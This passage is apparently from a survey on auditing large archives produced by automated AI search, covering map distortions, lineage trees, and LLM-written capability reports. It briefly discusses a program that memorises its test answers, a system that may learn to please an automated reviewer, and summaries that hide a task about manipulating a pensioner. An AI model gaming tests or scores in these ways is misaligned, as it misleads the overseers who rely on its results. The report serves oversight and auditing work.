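The algorithm tunes the width σᵢ separately for each entry so that all entries have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user controls through the perplexity setting. It then averages the probabilities for each pair to get pᵢⱼ, and computes similar probabilities qᵢⱼ from the positions of the dots on the page. Finally, it moves the dots to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). UMAP uses a different formula with much the same goal.

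Adding the same constant C to every squared distance does not change the t-SNE map, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for p(j | i) by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Suppose an archive has two groups, with a distance of 1 between entries in the same group and 3 between entries in different groups. Adding 99 to the squared distances of 1 and 9 gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. t-SNE can still draw exactly the same two islands, even though entries in different groups are now only slightly farther apart than entries in the same group.

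### How badly t-SNE and UMAP distort

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that, for any strongly clustered data set, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and the same t-SNE maps. They built one such data set from real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The pairs of cells had the same order of closeness as in the original, so the map still showed correctly which cells were neighbours, but it overstated how separate the groups were.

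Very similar data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all equally far apart, and changed the distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew very different shapes. They constructed these cases deliberately, but in many high-dimensional data sets the points are almost equally far apart, so an archive of embeddings may have the same problem.

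The way t-SNE treats outliers is a more serious concern for an auditor. Each entry's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away the neighbours are, so t-SNE draws an entry close to some others even when it is unlike all of them. Bergam and colleagues tested this on a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

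They also mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics with t-SNE, using text embeddings of the kind an auditor would use. Adding 1,100 artificial outliers did not blur the topics on the map, but adding 220 points designed to disrupt neighbour relations halved its silhouette score, a measure of how distinct the groups look. In preliminary tests, UMAP had similar problems but was less sensitive to a single disruptive point.

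Biologists have argued for years about whether such maps are worth drawing. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of the 30 cells. The maps also distorted the relations between cell types. For each type, the ranking of its nearest types on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the ranking in the original data. Chari and Pachter conclude that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

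Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that exact neighbours and distances are the wrong test for a biologist who wants to see cell types. They checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same type. The figure was above 90% on every data set for t-SNE and UMAP, but below 62% for two-dimensional PCA and for a method that Chari and Pachter had designed to force any data into the shape of an elephant. Because the cell types had come from clustering, Lause and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

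Both results can hold, because a map can replace most of a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type. An auditor can therefore reasonably look for similar entries in a dense patch on a t-SNE or UMAP map, but the size of the gap between two patches is not good evidence of how different they are. People often read it that way, and *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers to find out how common the mistake is. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a map can also show a path between groups that does not exist in the data. An auditor looking for a gradual change of direction could easily mistake such a path for one.

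Changing the random seed can also rearrange the map. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) reports repeated UMAP runs on nerve-fibre data with the same default settings. On one map, points of one class appeared between points of another, but on a second map they did not. An auditor should draw the map with several seeds and disregard any pattern that appears only once.

### Clustering before or after projection

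Clustering the dots on the finished map produces clusters that match the islands the reader sees, but it also carries over any errors in the map. In the two-group example above, this method would produce two well-separated clusters whether the real distances were 1 and 3 or 10 and 10.4.

Lause and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on the two-dimensional maps and found that it recovered the cell types much better from t-SNE and UMAP than from PCA. They did this to evaluate the maps, though, and advise against using two-dimensional maps for further calculations. They also recommend checking any insight from a map in the original data.

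It is safer to cluster the original embeddings first, or a version that PCA has reduced to perhaps 50 dimensions, and then colour the dots on the map by cluster. If one cluster appears in three different places, the reader can see that the map and the clustering disagree and can look at the entries. Clustering in the original space can also be inaccurate. De Bodt and colleagues point out that clustering arguably distorts data more than a map does, because it reduces each entry to a single label.

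### AI Scientist Mission Control

*AI Scientist Mission Control* (AIMC; Pal and Mueller, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a set of linked charts for people who oversee systems that write research papers. Pal and Mueller tried it on papers from FARS, a system from the company Analemma that carries out AI research without human help.

FARS (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs many research projects in parallel. In each project, one group of agents reads the literature and proposes a hypothesis, and others plan the experiments, run them and write the paper. The developers gave FARS nine starting topics and encouraged it to explore beyond them. The first public run produced 166 papers on 67 topics, and FARS saved the proposals, code, logs and results along with the papers.

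Pal and Mueller began their study while that run was still going on, so they analysed only the first 103 papers. Their main chart, the "semantic landscape", is a t-SNE map with a dot for each paper, coloured by review score and sized by novelty. Four panels show papers 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–103, with earlier papers in grey. Later papers increasingly appeared in parts of the map that had been sparse, although Pal and Mueller had expected the clusters to become tighter as FARS wrote more papers. They read this as a sign that FARS kept exploring new directions while continuing to work on established ones.

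That reading may be correct, but the chart is weak evidence for it. A map with only 25 dots is mostly empty, so later papers would have filled some of the gaps even if FARS had drawn all its papers from the same mix of topics. One check would be to repeatedly shuffle the paper numbers, redraw the four panels, and see whether the real order shows more expansion than the shuffled ones. Pal and Mueller do not report such a test. Comparing the original embeddings from different periods would also avoid the distortions of t-SNE.

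Two other charts track the subject matter directly. Pal and Mueller extracted keywords from the papers, treated each keyword as a topic, and grouped related keywords into broader themes. The theme chart shows each theme's share of the papers as the run progressed, and the topic chart is a heatmap of individual topics over time. Broad themes remained active for long periods, while many topics appeared in short bursts and faded, sometimes returning later.

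FARS worked on several papers at once, so the paper numbers give only an approximate order. Pal and Mueller therefore smoothed both charts by averaging over a window of ten papers. A topic that occurs in one paper then appears as a 10% share across about ten positions, so some of the short bursts could be single papers. A reader would need the unsmoothed counts to find out.

A category called "Other Topics" kept a steady share of the papers throughout the run, which Pal and Mueller take as evidence that FARS continually explored less common subjects. But the category contains whatever did not fit the main themes, so its contents could change completely while its share stayed the same. If a system began to write about something its overseers had never asked for, the first papers would probably be put in this category, so an auditor should open it first and compare its early papers with its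 late ones.

The novelty score comes from the keywords too. If f(w) is how often keyword w occurs in the collection, then

novelty of a paper = the average of 1 / f(w) over the paper's keywords.

If a paper's three keywords occur 20 times, 10 times and once in the collection, its score is (0.05 + 0.10 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.38. Nearly all of the score comes from the rare keyword, which might refer to a new idea or just be an unusual name for an old one. The score compares papers only with others in the collection, so it cannot show whether an idea is new to science.

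The score has a more serious drawback for anyone watching for a change of direction, because it falls as a new direction grows. A single paper whose keywords occur nowhere else scores 1. If FARS followed it with nine more papers on the same subject, with the same keywords, all ten would score 0.1, including the first.

A final chart plots novelty against review score, with lines at the two medians, so that people can start with papers above the median on both. The scores come from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewing service, which gave 75.7% of the papers between 5 and 6 points. Later papers generally scored higher. Pal and Mueller suggest that quality improved, but they warn that errors in AI-written papers and AI-written reviews may compound. Scores would also rise if the system had learned to write papers that an automated reviewer rates highly.

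Tang and colleagues collected 282 human reviews from volunteers, covering 140 of the 166 FARS papers, and report narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems as recurring faults. The automated reviews that Pal and Mueller analysed also criticised narrow evaluation, and did so more often for later papers. Pal and Mueller did not check the automated scores against the human ones.

The paper describing the tool acknowledges most of its limits. The tool was tested on one collection from one system, and the automatically extracted keywords may contain errors. The t-SNE layout may change with the embedding model and the settings, so the paper advises against treating it as definitive evidence of how the collected papers are related. No domain experts have formally evaluated the tool, so it is unknown whether someone using these charts would notice a problem sooner than someone reading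 20 randomly chosen papers from the collection.

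## Lineage trees and phylogenies

Clusters group entries that look alike, but they don't show where the entries came from. Two entries with unrelated parents can be close together on a map, and an entry can be far from its own parent. To trace descent, an auditor needs an entry's lineage, which is its chain of ancestors, or the phylogeny, which is the tree of all the lineages in a run. Biologists have to estimate phylogenies from DNA and fossils, but search software can record each entry's parents when it creates the entry.

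### Recording parents and pruning the tree

When the search creates an entry, the tracker adds a node to the tree and links it to its parent's node. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications*, prove that the time each addition takes doesn't grow with the length of the run. The record is exact, but it needs memory for every entry that ever existed. Common simulations of evolution produce around 200 million births a day, so their trackers usually prune the tree by deleting branches that have died out.

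To prune, the tracker counts how many child branches of each node still have a living member, meaning one that the search has kept. When the search removes an entry, the tracker does the following:

1. Mark the entry's node as no longer alive.
2. If no child branch of that node is alive, delete the node and lower its parent's count by one.
3. Move up to the parent and repeat step 2, stopping at the first ancestor that is alive or still has a living branch.

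Suppose a search like the one behind the imaginary archive has created these ten tasks.

| Task | Parent | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | arithmetic |
| 2 | 1 | arithmetic |
| 3 | 1 | coding |
| 4 | 3 | persuasion |
| 5 | 4 | persuasion |
| 6 | 4 | persuasion |
| 7 | 2 | arithmetic |
| 8 | 2 | arithmetic |
| 9 | 3 | coding |
| 10 | 3 | coding |

The search then overwrites tasks 1 to 6, in that order. Tasks 1 to 4 stay in the tree at first because they have living descendants. Task 5 has none, so the tracker deletes its node when the search overwrites it. When the search overwrites task 6, task 4 has no living descendants left, so the tracker deletes both nodes. The remaining tree has task 1 at the top, tasks 2 and 3 below it, and tasks 7 to 10 at the bottom. It looks like the history of a search that made only arithmetic and coding tasks, but the three deleted tasks were about persuasion.

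Moreno and colleagues point out that pruning adds no uncertainty to later analyses, which is true for questions about the ancestors of surviving entries. But an auditor also wants to know what the search tried and abandoned, and pruning deletes those branches. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (Lalejini, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to fill in a program's missing test results from its nearest tested relative. Pruning removes close relatives that left no living descendants, so this method can't use them, though Lalejini and colleagues expect the savings to outweigh the loss.

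Searches driven by language models have much less reason to prune. An entry's number and its parent's number fit in 16 bytes, so the parent links for all 3.1 million candidates that Gupta and colleagues released would take about 50 megabytes. An auditor still has reason to ask whether a tree is complete, because pruning is a standard feature of tracking software such as *Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodriguez-Papa and Moreno, 2024). *Phylotrack* also lets users choose what a node stands for, such as a single program or a group of programs with the same behaviour. Larger groups save memory, but the tree no longer shows changes within a group.

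### Rebuilding a tree from inherited markers

A central tracker becomes impractical when a run is spread over many processors. The tracker has to confirm that no processor still holds a descendant of a branch before deleting it, and one lost message can disconnect a large part of the tree.

Hereditary stratigraphy avoids central tracking by storing evidence of ancestry in each entry. Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models*, compare it to stretches of DNA that have no effect on an organism. Each entry inherits its parent's list of random markers and adds a new one. If two fifth-generation entries carry the lists 7-2-9-4-4 and 7-2-9-1-8, their lineages separated after the third generation. Software can rebuild the whole tree by merging the lists' shared beginnings.

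The rebuilt tree is approximate, partly because markers can match by chance. Two unrelated one-bit markers agree half the time, so on average the method places a split one marker too late. With one-byte markers, the average error is 1/255 of a marker. Analysts can correct averages for this error, but they can't tell which individual splits are wrong.

Entries also have to discard old markers to save space. If an entry keeps 64 evenly spaced markers from a run of 5 million generations, they are 78,125 generations apart, and the method can't date a split more precisely than that. Most splits between surviving lineages are fairly recent, so many runs use "tilted" retention, which keeps recent markers close together and lets the gaps widen further back.

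The method works at scales where keeping complete records is infeasible. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rebuilt two trees, each from a billion sampled genomes, in 2.6 and 2.9 hours. The simulations that produced the genomes covered 954 trillion births.

*Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) reports similar runs on a chip with 883,350 processor cores. The experimenters kept about one genome in a million. A hardware fault corrupted 0.03% of the genomes they extracted, but they could keep using the chip for two months. The lineages also revealed a fault in the simulation. Under neutral conditions they should have moved across the chip at random, but many travelled from bottom to top because entries migrated slightly more often in that direction. An auditor could look for a similar pattern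 in a program search, such as most surviving lineages passing through one island.

| Method | What it stores | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full tracking | a link for every birth | no parent links, unless messages get lost |
| Pruned tracking | links between surviving entries and their ancestors | every abandoned direction |
| Tracking by group | links between groups | changes within a group |
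| Inherited markers | a list of markers in each sampled entry | exact dates of splits, and branches that nobody sampled |

Inherited markers can preserve evidence of an abandoned search direction if someone sampled one of its members before it died out. But if only one genome in a million is sampled, a small or short-lived branch would probably be missing from the record.

### Measuring the shape of a tree

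The most recent common ancestor (MRCA) of a set of entries is the latest entry from which they all descend. Its depth is the number of links between it and the root. In the ten-task example, the MRCA of the four surviving tasks is task 1, at depth 0. If the search dropped tasks 7 and 8, the MRCA would become task 3, at depth 1.

A jump in the depth of the MRCA means that every line of descent but one has died out. Selection usually speeds this up, but lines also die out by chance, so a jump doesn't prove that the search favoured the survivors. MRCA depth can also miss a takeover. If one early elite survives in a cell that the search rarely reaches, the MRCA of the whole archive stays near the root even when all the recent entries descend from a single late program. Computing the MRCA of the latest hundred entries separately would reveal this.

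Phylogenetic diversity measures how distantly related the entries are. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021) use two versions in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?* One is mean pairwise distance, the average number of links on the shortest path between two living entries. In their example, a small population with five kinds of solution that all share a parent has a mean distance of 2, while another with only two kinds, whose lineages separated long ago, has a mean distance of 6.

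The second version, evolutionary distinctiveness, gives each entry its own score:

distinctiveness of an entry = Σ (age of branch ÷ number of living entries it leads to), summed over the branches from the root to the entry.

An entry alone at the end of a 300-generation branch scores 300. If three entries share a branch for 290 generations and then separate for the last ten, each scores 290 ÷ 3 + 10, or about 107. An auditor who can read only a few entries could start with the highest-scoring ones, which have no close living relatives.

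Tree balance is the degree to which each fork divides the descendants evenly. The J1 index, which Manojlović, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Expected and minimal values of a universal tree balance index*, measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. Give each archived entry a size of 1 and every other entry a size of 0. For each node i with archived descendants, let nᵢ be the number of those descendants, cᵢ the number of its children, and pᵢⱼ the share of the nᵢ descendants in the branch that starts with child j, including j itself. Then

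J1 = Σᵢ nᵢWᵢ ÷ Σᵢ nᵢ

Wᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ ÷ log cᵢ, or 0 if node i has only one child.

Wᵢ is the balance score of a single fork. *Spatial structure governs the mode of tumour evolution* defines it in the same way for trees of cancer cells. The score equals 1 when all the branches are the same size and approaches 0 when one branch accounts for nearly all of the total size. J1 is the average of these scores, weighted towards forks with more descendants.

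In a chain, every node except the last has one child. All the Wᵢ are therefore 0, and so is J1.

The pruned ten-task tree is a symmetric binary tree. Task 1 has four archived descendants, two in each branch, so

W₁ = −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) ÷ log 2 = 1.

Tasks 2 and 3 each have two archived descendants, one per branch, so W₂ and W₃ are also 1. The index is

J1 = (4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ (4 + 2 + 2) = 1.

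The table compares four trees with four archived entries each.

| Shape | J1 | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each entry the parent of the next | 0 | 1.67 |
| Star, four children of one discarded parent | 1 | 2.00 |
| Symmetric binary tree | 1 | 3.33 |
| Lopsided binary tree, one entry splitting off at each fork | 0.89 | 3.17 |

The star and the symmetric tree have the same J1 but very different distances, so it is worth reporting both measures. The lopsided tree has a surprisingly high J1 because it is so small. A tree of the same shape with 64 entries has a J1 of about 0.18.

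A real tree's J1 should be compared with the value expected from random growth rather than with 1. If a tree grows by repeatedly splitting a random tip in two, its expected J1 at 64 tips is about 0.80, according to the formula that Manojlović and colleagues give. A search that favours high scores doesn't pick its parents at random, so a set of trees simulated with the search's own selection rule would be an even better benchmark. Tree balance also features in a replication of Picbreeder (a website where visitors bred pictures) described in the section on measuring drift.

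### What these measures predict

The shape of a tree reflects how a search works. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) reports that all three factors leave clear traces in that shape. This also makes a change in shape hard to interpret, because either a stricter selection rule or a new division into islands could have caused it.

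Hernandez and colleagues tested whether phylogenetic diversity predicts success on five problems, each with five ways of choosing parents. Three of these protect diversity. The other two, choosing at random and choosing the best of a small random group, were controls. They compared a phylogenetic measure, mean pairwise distance, with the more usual measure of diversity, the number of different behaviours in the population. The two measures were not consistently correlated, and sometimes one rose as the other fell.

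One of the problems was an artificial test that rewards a search for exploring many paths at once. Leaving out random choice, the methods that kept more phylogenetic diversity ended with better solutions, whereas the number of behaviours showed no such pattern. The experimenters also calculated transfer entropy,

I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₋ₖ | Yₜ₋ₖ),

which is how much the diversity X of k generations ago tells us about the current quality Y beyond what the quality at that time already tells us. For the three methods that protect diversity, phylogenetic diversity was much more informative than the number of behaviours, even tens of thousands of generations ahead.

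On the other four problems, which included writing programs and designing sorting networks, both measures were much less predictive. Phylogenetic diversity was still the better predictor wherever there was a clear difference. But even on the artificial test, there was no consistent link between phylogenetic diversity and final quality across individual runs of the same method. The link was negative for one method, and for another, a strong positive link in the pilot data disappeared when the experimenters repeated the runs.

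Hernandez and colleagues call their results strong evidence that phylogenetic diversity is generally the better predictor. That may be fair when comparing search methods over many runs, but an auditor usually has one run, and the study gives little reason to use that run's diversity score to predict its outcome. The study also measured success by the search's own quality score, so it can't show whether a diverse tree is more or less likely to contain something the overseers would object to.

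### Drawing a tree

A tree with its root at the top quickly becomes too wide to read. A radial tree puts the root in the centre and each generation on a larger ring, where there is more room. EvoMaestro draws runs this way. Readers can see which branches grew and which stopped early, but position shows only descent, so two branches on opposite sides may contain nearly identical programs.

Software can also save space by collapsing lineages. It draws each stretch where every entry has only one child as a single line, labelled with the number of steps. A lineage of 900 programs with three forks becomes four lines. The forks remain visible, but the drawing hides any change of subject within a collapsed stretch, where one can happen just as easily as at a fork.

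Patterson, Karns and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Neuroevolution with Genetic Distance Projections*, combine ancestry with similarity. They study a search that evolves neural networks, and describe each network by a list of ones and zeros that records which nodes and connections it has. A second neural network then places a dot for each evolved network, adjusting the positions to minimise

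(‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ − γ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖)²,

where gᵢ and gⱼ are two lists, vᵢ and vⱼ are the positions of their dots, and γ is a scaling factor. Arrows lead from parents to children. A long arrow therefore suggests a large change in structure, although some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions and the lists ignore the strengths of the connections.

One of these drawings revealed a bug in crossover, which combines two parents into one child. Crossover was supposed to produce 20% of the networks, but far fewer had arrows from two parents. The code allowed crossover only when all ten islands were full, and the search emptied and refilled the worst island after every 150 networks, so crossover was off most of the time. Someone could also have found the bug by counting the entries with two parents, but they would have had to think of checking this first.

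### Code Evolution Graphs

Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, adapt this kind of drawing to programs written by language models. Each node of the graph is a program, recorded as

vᵢ = (fᵢ, xᵢ, mᵢ),

where fᵢ is its score on a scale from 0 to 1, xᵢ is a list of features of its code, and mᵢ holds its name, its place in the run and the numbers of its parents. A link runs from each parent to each child.

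Most of the features come from the abstract syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts, such as a condition inside a loop. These features count the parts and measure how deeply they are nested and how evenly they branch. Others measure complexity, including the number of independent paths through the code and its length in tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language. One version of the graph shows how the programs change along the first principal component of the syntax-tree features, and another shows how their length changes. Larger dots mark programs that served as parents more often.

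The study covers two systems that use language models to design algorithms. By default, LLaMEA keeps one parent and makes one child at a time. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) keeps four parents and makes 20 children per round. The direct comparison covers two problems and uses LLaMEA-HPO, a version of LLaMEA that also tunes each program's numerical settings.

In the bin-packing problem, items arrive one at a time and the program must fit them into as few bins as possible. EoH's programs stayed close together in the feature space and showed no clear exploration, while LLaMEA-HPO's moved further. In the travelling salesperson problem, where the program helps find the shortest route through a set of cities, LLaMEA-HPO came close to the best possible result within 20 evaluations and then stopped improving. EoH was slower to find a good solution. No feature of its programs' code correlated strongly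 with their scores, which van Stein and colleagues take as a sign that the model couldn't find useful changes.

These graphs show that the two systems behaved differently, but not why. The systems differ in the number of parents, the number of children and the tuning of settings, any of which could be the cause. The paper's conclusion also says that both systems explored new structures, which is hard to reconcile with its description of EoH on bin packing.

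Code tended to grow longer as the runs went on, especially when LLaMEA used GPT-4o. More complex programs scored better on bin packing and on minimizing an unknown function, but worse on the travelling salesperson problem. If scores also improve as a run continues, part of the positive correlation may reflect that longer programs came later. Readers can't tell from code growth alone in such a graph whether the search is making progress.

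The features also have a large blind spot, part of which the paper acknowledges. A badly tuned program has the same syntax-tree features as a well-tuned one with the same structure. Changing "less than" to "greater than" could reverse what a program does without changing the size or shape of its syntax tree.

### More than one parent

Crossover can give an entry two parents, which turns the tree into a network where two entries can have several most recent common ancestors. J1 no longer applies, because it assumes that every entry sits in a single branch. Full tracking still works, since the tracker can store two parent links per entry. But more ancestors have living descendants, so pruning saves less memory than Moreno and colleagues estimated for entries with one parent.

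In systems like AlphaEvolve, the model is also given other programs as inspiration, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a parent. If every program counts as the child of one parent and three inspirations, it can have up to 4⁵ = 1,024 ancestors five generations back. In a run of 1,000 programs, nearly every early program might then be an ancestor of nearly every late one, and an auditor would learn very little from the network. Leaving out the inspirations gives a simple tree but hides what the model took from them. A better log would store and label both kinds of link, so that the auditor can show or hide the inspirations.

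### Ideas that no parent contained

In a classical evolutionary algorithm, everything in a child comes from its parents or from a random change. When a language model generates the child, it can also draw on its training. It might replace a slow sorting program with a well-known fast method that no earlier program in the run contained. The tree would show an ordinary parent-child link, as if the fast method had developed from the slow one.

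The results of van Stein and colleagues are indirect evidence that models contribute something of their own. On a t-SNE map, programs by GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o occupied different regions, which they call coding "fingerprints". The experiment used a handful of runs per model, and each LLaMEA run also formed its own cluster, so some of the separation may come from the runs. Newer models may also have different habits. The result concerns style and doesn't trace any particular idea to a model's training.

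An auditor can narrow down where an idea came from by comparing the child with the model's full input, including the inspirations and the instructions. Anything in the child with no counterpart in that input probably came from the model. The auditor can also give the model the same instructions several times without the parent. If the idea keeps appearing, the parent probably wasn't its source. Van Stein and colleagues included similar runs as a baseline, in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote programs without parents, but they used them to compare search methods, not to trace ideas.

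Distances in the tree are also less informative when a language model makes the changes. Lalejini and colleagues assume that close relatives get similar scores, and they expect this to hold if mutations are not too frequent. A language model can rewrite an entire program in one step, so a parent and child may have almost nothing in common.

### What a parent link can prove

Parent links are most useful for finding where a trait began. Suppose an auditor discovers a program that stores the answers to its test cases and has 64 ancestors. If every descendant of the first such program kept the trait, the auditor can check the middle of the chain, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. About six checks will find the first program with the trait and its parent. If the trait disappeared and returned along the way, the auditor has to read more of the chain.

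If the log is complete, the lineage shows which program the system gave the model to edit, and when, but not why the model made the change. It may have come from an instruction, an inspiration or the aim of raising the score, and any explanation the model attached is unverified. Repeating the same step many times with the parent's score or the inspirations altered would show whether they affect how often the trick appears.

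A tree also shows every link as equally important. A hundred programs in one branch may differ only in their variable names, while a single child elsewhere may be the one entry that people need to know about. In the ten-task example, the links from task 3 to task 4 and to task 9 look the same, but only task 4 introduced persuasion.

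## How language models turn an archive into a written report

Readers have to interpret maps and trees themselves. Many systems now have a language model write a plain-English report on the archive instead. An archive is often too large for the model to read at once, so these systems condense it in stages. Each entry first gets a one- or two-sentence description. A clustering algorithm groups the descriptions, and the model names and explains each group. The model then merges the explanations into an overall summary.

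At each stage the model works mainly from the previous stage's output, so anything missing from a description is unlikely to reach the summary. Suppose one of the persuasion tasks in the imaginary archive asks a model to talk a pensioner into donating her savings, and its description is "write a letter on behalf of a charity". The task might be put in a cluster called "Letter writing", and the final report would mention that the model is good at writing letters, though no single step would look like a mistake.

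### From task to archive in Automated Capability Discovery

Lu and colleagues published the prompts for every stage of Automated Capability Discovery, the system from the first section in which a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, so readers can trace an entry from the archive into the report. The study dates from February 2025 and used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3-8B), so its findings about their abilities are out of date, but such reports are still typically written in these stages.

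When the scientist invents a task, it writes the code along with a name, a short description, the capability the task is meant to measure, and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Like the explanations attached to program edits, these fields record only what the model intended.

For the novelty filter, the system embeds these fields together with an example instruction and a note of whether the subject succeeded. GPT-4o then compares the new task with its five nearest neighbours. The suggested criteria in the prompt are the topic, the difficulty, the capabilities measured, and whether the subject succeeded. A near copy of an old task could therefore pass as new because the subject failed it this time. That suits a search for surprising failures, but it makes the number of tasks on a topic a poor measure of how varied they are.

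The subject attempts each task five times and succeeds if it passes at least 60% of the attempts. Lu and colleagues flattened the embeddings of the 1,330 archived tasks with t-SNE, then grouped them into 25 clusters using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 16.

### The three steps of the Capability Report

GPT-4o then wrote what Lu and colleagues call a Capability Report. The model picked notable examples from each cluster, explained each cluster, and merged the explanations into an overall summary. The table also includes the two earlier stages.

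| Stage | What the model receives | What it has to write | What the next stage loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a task | Some earlier tasks, and the results of trying out the new one | Name, description, capability, difficulty | The code, the instructions and the subject's answers |
| Naming a cluster | Name, description and capability of each task in it | A label of up to ten words, and the overall capability | Most differences between the tasks |
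| Picking examples | The cluster's tasks, with the subject's answers and success rate | Up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures | The answers to all the other tasks |
| Explaining a cluster | The chosen examples, the names of all its tasks, and success rates by difficulty | A comment on each example, a brief conclusion and "insights" | Whatever the comments leave out |
| Overall summary | The cluster explanations and overall statistics | Abstract, summary, and lists of surprising capabilities and failures | |

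The model picks at most six examples from each of the 25 clusters, or at most 150 of the 1,330 tasks. The other 1,180 or more appear in the explanations only as a name and as part of a percentage.

The naming prompt instructs the model to write very specific labels and avoid general terms such as "problem-solving", but one of the 25 labels ends with that phrase. A more basic problem is that the prompt contains the tasks of only one cluster, so the model cannot check whether its label would fit another cluster equally well. Two clusters, for example, have the similar labels "Puzzle-solving and creation involving logic, language, and geometry" and "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning".

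The second of these, with 185 tasks, is the largest group in the archive, and it may not be a real cluster. HDBSCAN normally leaves some entries unassigned, but the 25 groups together contain all 1,330 tasks. In two further runs with other models, the groups again account for every task, and the largest one again has the vaguest name. The most likely explanation is that the largest group in each run contains the tasks HDBSCAN could not place, although Lu and colleagues don't say so. The group of 185 also appears to be missing from the contents page of the published sample report. If so, the report has no chapter on 14% of the archive, including the tasks that were least like the others.

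### One claim on its way to the summary

The sample report shows how a small observation can turn into a general claim. Its first chapter covers 34 tasks about step-by-step instructions, and the first two examples are about origami. In one, the subject had to describe the result of folding a square of paper in half in four directions, unfolding it each time. It correctly described a square with creases in the shape of an asterisk. GPT-4o chose this as a surprising success because of the spatial reasoning it required. The chapter's conclusion also mentions spatial reasoning, and the report's overview generalizes this to "a surprising proficiency in spatial reasoning".

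The archive contained much better evidence on that question. A cluster of 51 tasks on spatial manipulation and navigation had a success rate of 74.5%, the third lowest of the 25 clusters. The overview doesn't mention this cluster. It includes limitations in spatial reasoning in a remark about chess and finding paths, but doesn't reconcile them with the praise for origami.

The puzzle-solving cluster is a larger omission from the overview. The subject failed about 30% of the cluster's 104 tasks, which by the published rates is 31 of the roughly 143 failures in the whole archive. The overview does list game design among the surprising failures, though that cluster has only four failures in 22 tasks. A later chapter covers puzzles, but a reader who stopped at the overview would miss more than a fifth of the failures. A plain list of clusters sorted by success rate, lowest first, would have put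 the puzzle cluster near the top.

The report also contains smaller slips. In the abstract, GPT-4o called the subject "GPT-4", the name of an older model. The chapter on instructions gives a success rate of 92.94%, while Lu and colleagues list 97.1% for the same 34 tasks. The first figure matches 158 passes in 170 attempts and the second matches 33 of 34 tasks solved, so both may be right, but the report doesn't explain that there are two ways of counting.

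The choice of examples is probably the weakest step. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to predict which tasks people would find surprising, it sometimes picked trivial successes and missed failures that Lu and colleagues found surprising. Human raters didn't help much either, because they marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, so Lu and colleagues chose the paper's examples by hand. The automatic report still relies on the model's choice, and its prompts ask for surprising results rather than typical ones. Lu and colleagues recommend some manual review and advise using the system to supplement existing safety tests.

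### What the human survey tested

The figure of 92.2% for clear and valid tasks comes from a survey of people who had used language models before. For each task, they read the description, the instructions and GPT-4o's answer. They said whether the task made sense, how difficult it was, and whether the answer was correct. Lu and colleagues then compared these judgements with the automated scores, which come from a program or, for open-ended tasks, from a GPT-4o judge. The agreement had an F1 score of 0.86, where

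F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of answers accepted by the automated scorer that people also accepted, and recall is the share of answers accepted by people that the scorer also accepted. A precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.88, for example, give an F1 of 0.86.

This F1 may overstate how well the scorer judges answers, because a lenient scorer can get a high F1 when most answers are correct. If people accepted 75% of the answers, a scorer that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. Lu and colleagues elsewhere call their score "class-balanced", which may mean that they corrected for this.

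The automated scorer was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on the hardest tasks. Its pass rate hardly changed with difficulty, whereas the share of answers that people passed fell steeply. The success rates in the report are therefore probably too high for the clusters with the hardest tasks. People may have rejected some correct answers, because they had at most two minutes per task. The scorer also rejected some correct answers, including one that gave 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

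The survey tested the tasks and the scores, but not the report. Participants never saw the cluster names, the explanations or the overview. Lu and colleagues reproduce the report's opening pages in an appendix, but they describe no test of the report's accuracy there or elsewhere. The 92.2% figure is therefore not evidence that a Capability Report is accurate.

### The same subject with a different scientist

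A Capability Report is meant to describe the subject, but its contents also depend heavily on which model invented the tasks. Lu and colleagues ran the system for 5,000 rounds with three pairs of models.

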